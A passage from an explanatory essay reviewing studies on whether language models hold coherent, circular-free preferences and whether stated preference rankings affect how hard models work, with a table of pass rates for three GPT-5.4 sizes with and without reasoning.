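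They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers a month without pain to a day without pain, and the day to some other outcome, but prefers that other outcome to the month, its preferences are circular. A set of versions passed against an unrelated outcome only if the model chose each better version over that outcome at least as often as it chose any worse one. The table shows how often sets passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4, a model from the first half of 2026.

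| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The middle model did best in both columns. Three sizes from one family are too few to establish a general trend, but these results don't support the idea that coherence simply grows with capability.

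The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, and a model that passes 41% of the time is far from choosing at random. Its results may also be compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will often differ greatly in value, so a rough ranking is enough to avoid a cycle. Ranking two versions of the same outcome against a third takes much more precision. Larger models may have learned a rough ranking but not a precise one.

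Hägele and colleagues' finding about length is compatible with the benefit of reasoning, because they compared longer and shorter attempts by models that were already reasoning. When they allowed models to reason more, error-incoherence usually fell a little. Reasoning may therefore make a model more coherent overall, even though its errors still vary most on the questions where it reasons longest.

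Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what someone else wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' estimates of how much a person would pay for various things. A model that says someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should also say that the person would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The contradictions are in the models' beliefs about another person, so they don't show that the models' own goals conflict.

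### Rankings without motivation

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not affect how hard a model tries. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the earlier kind of survey with seven models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The outcomes involved religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, so by this measure the models were very coherent.

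They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome went with each.

Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models did have room to improve, since their work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved the work, and models did worse work when the outcome was harmful than when the prompt mentioned no outcome.

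These rankings predicted which of two outcomes a model would name, but they had no detectable effect on work that could supposedly bring one of them about. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and a person might also write equally good essays for two charities while preferring one. Still, a utility function is supposed to be a score that an agent acts to raise. A model with such a ranking is not necessarily divided, but the ranking is weak evidence that a single goal unifies its behaviour.

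Developers have since released stronger models that can work for longer without help, which may require a different kind of coherence. Two readers of RobertM's post argued that more capable agents are unlikely to become less coherent, because AI companies are training them to keep pursuing a goal through increasingly long tasks. An agent that spends a whole day on a program can't keep undoing its earlier work. It can finish the program, however, without consistent views on parrots, cars or the lives of people in different countries. Training on long tasks rewards a model for pursuing its assigned goal until the work is done, and the model could become very good at this without acquiring one set of preferences that governs everything it does.
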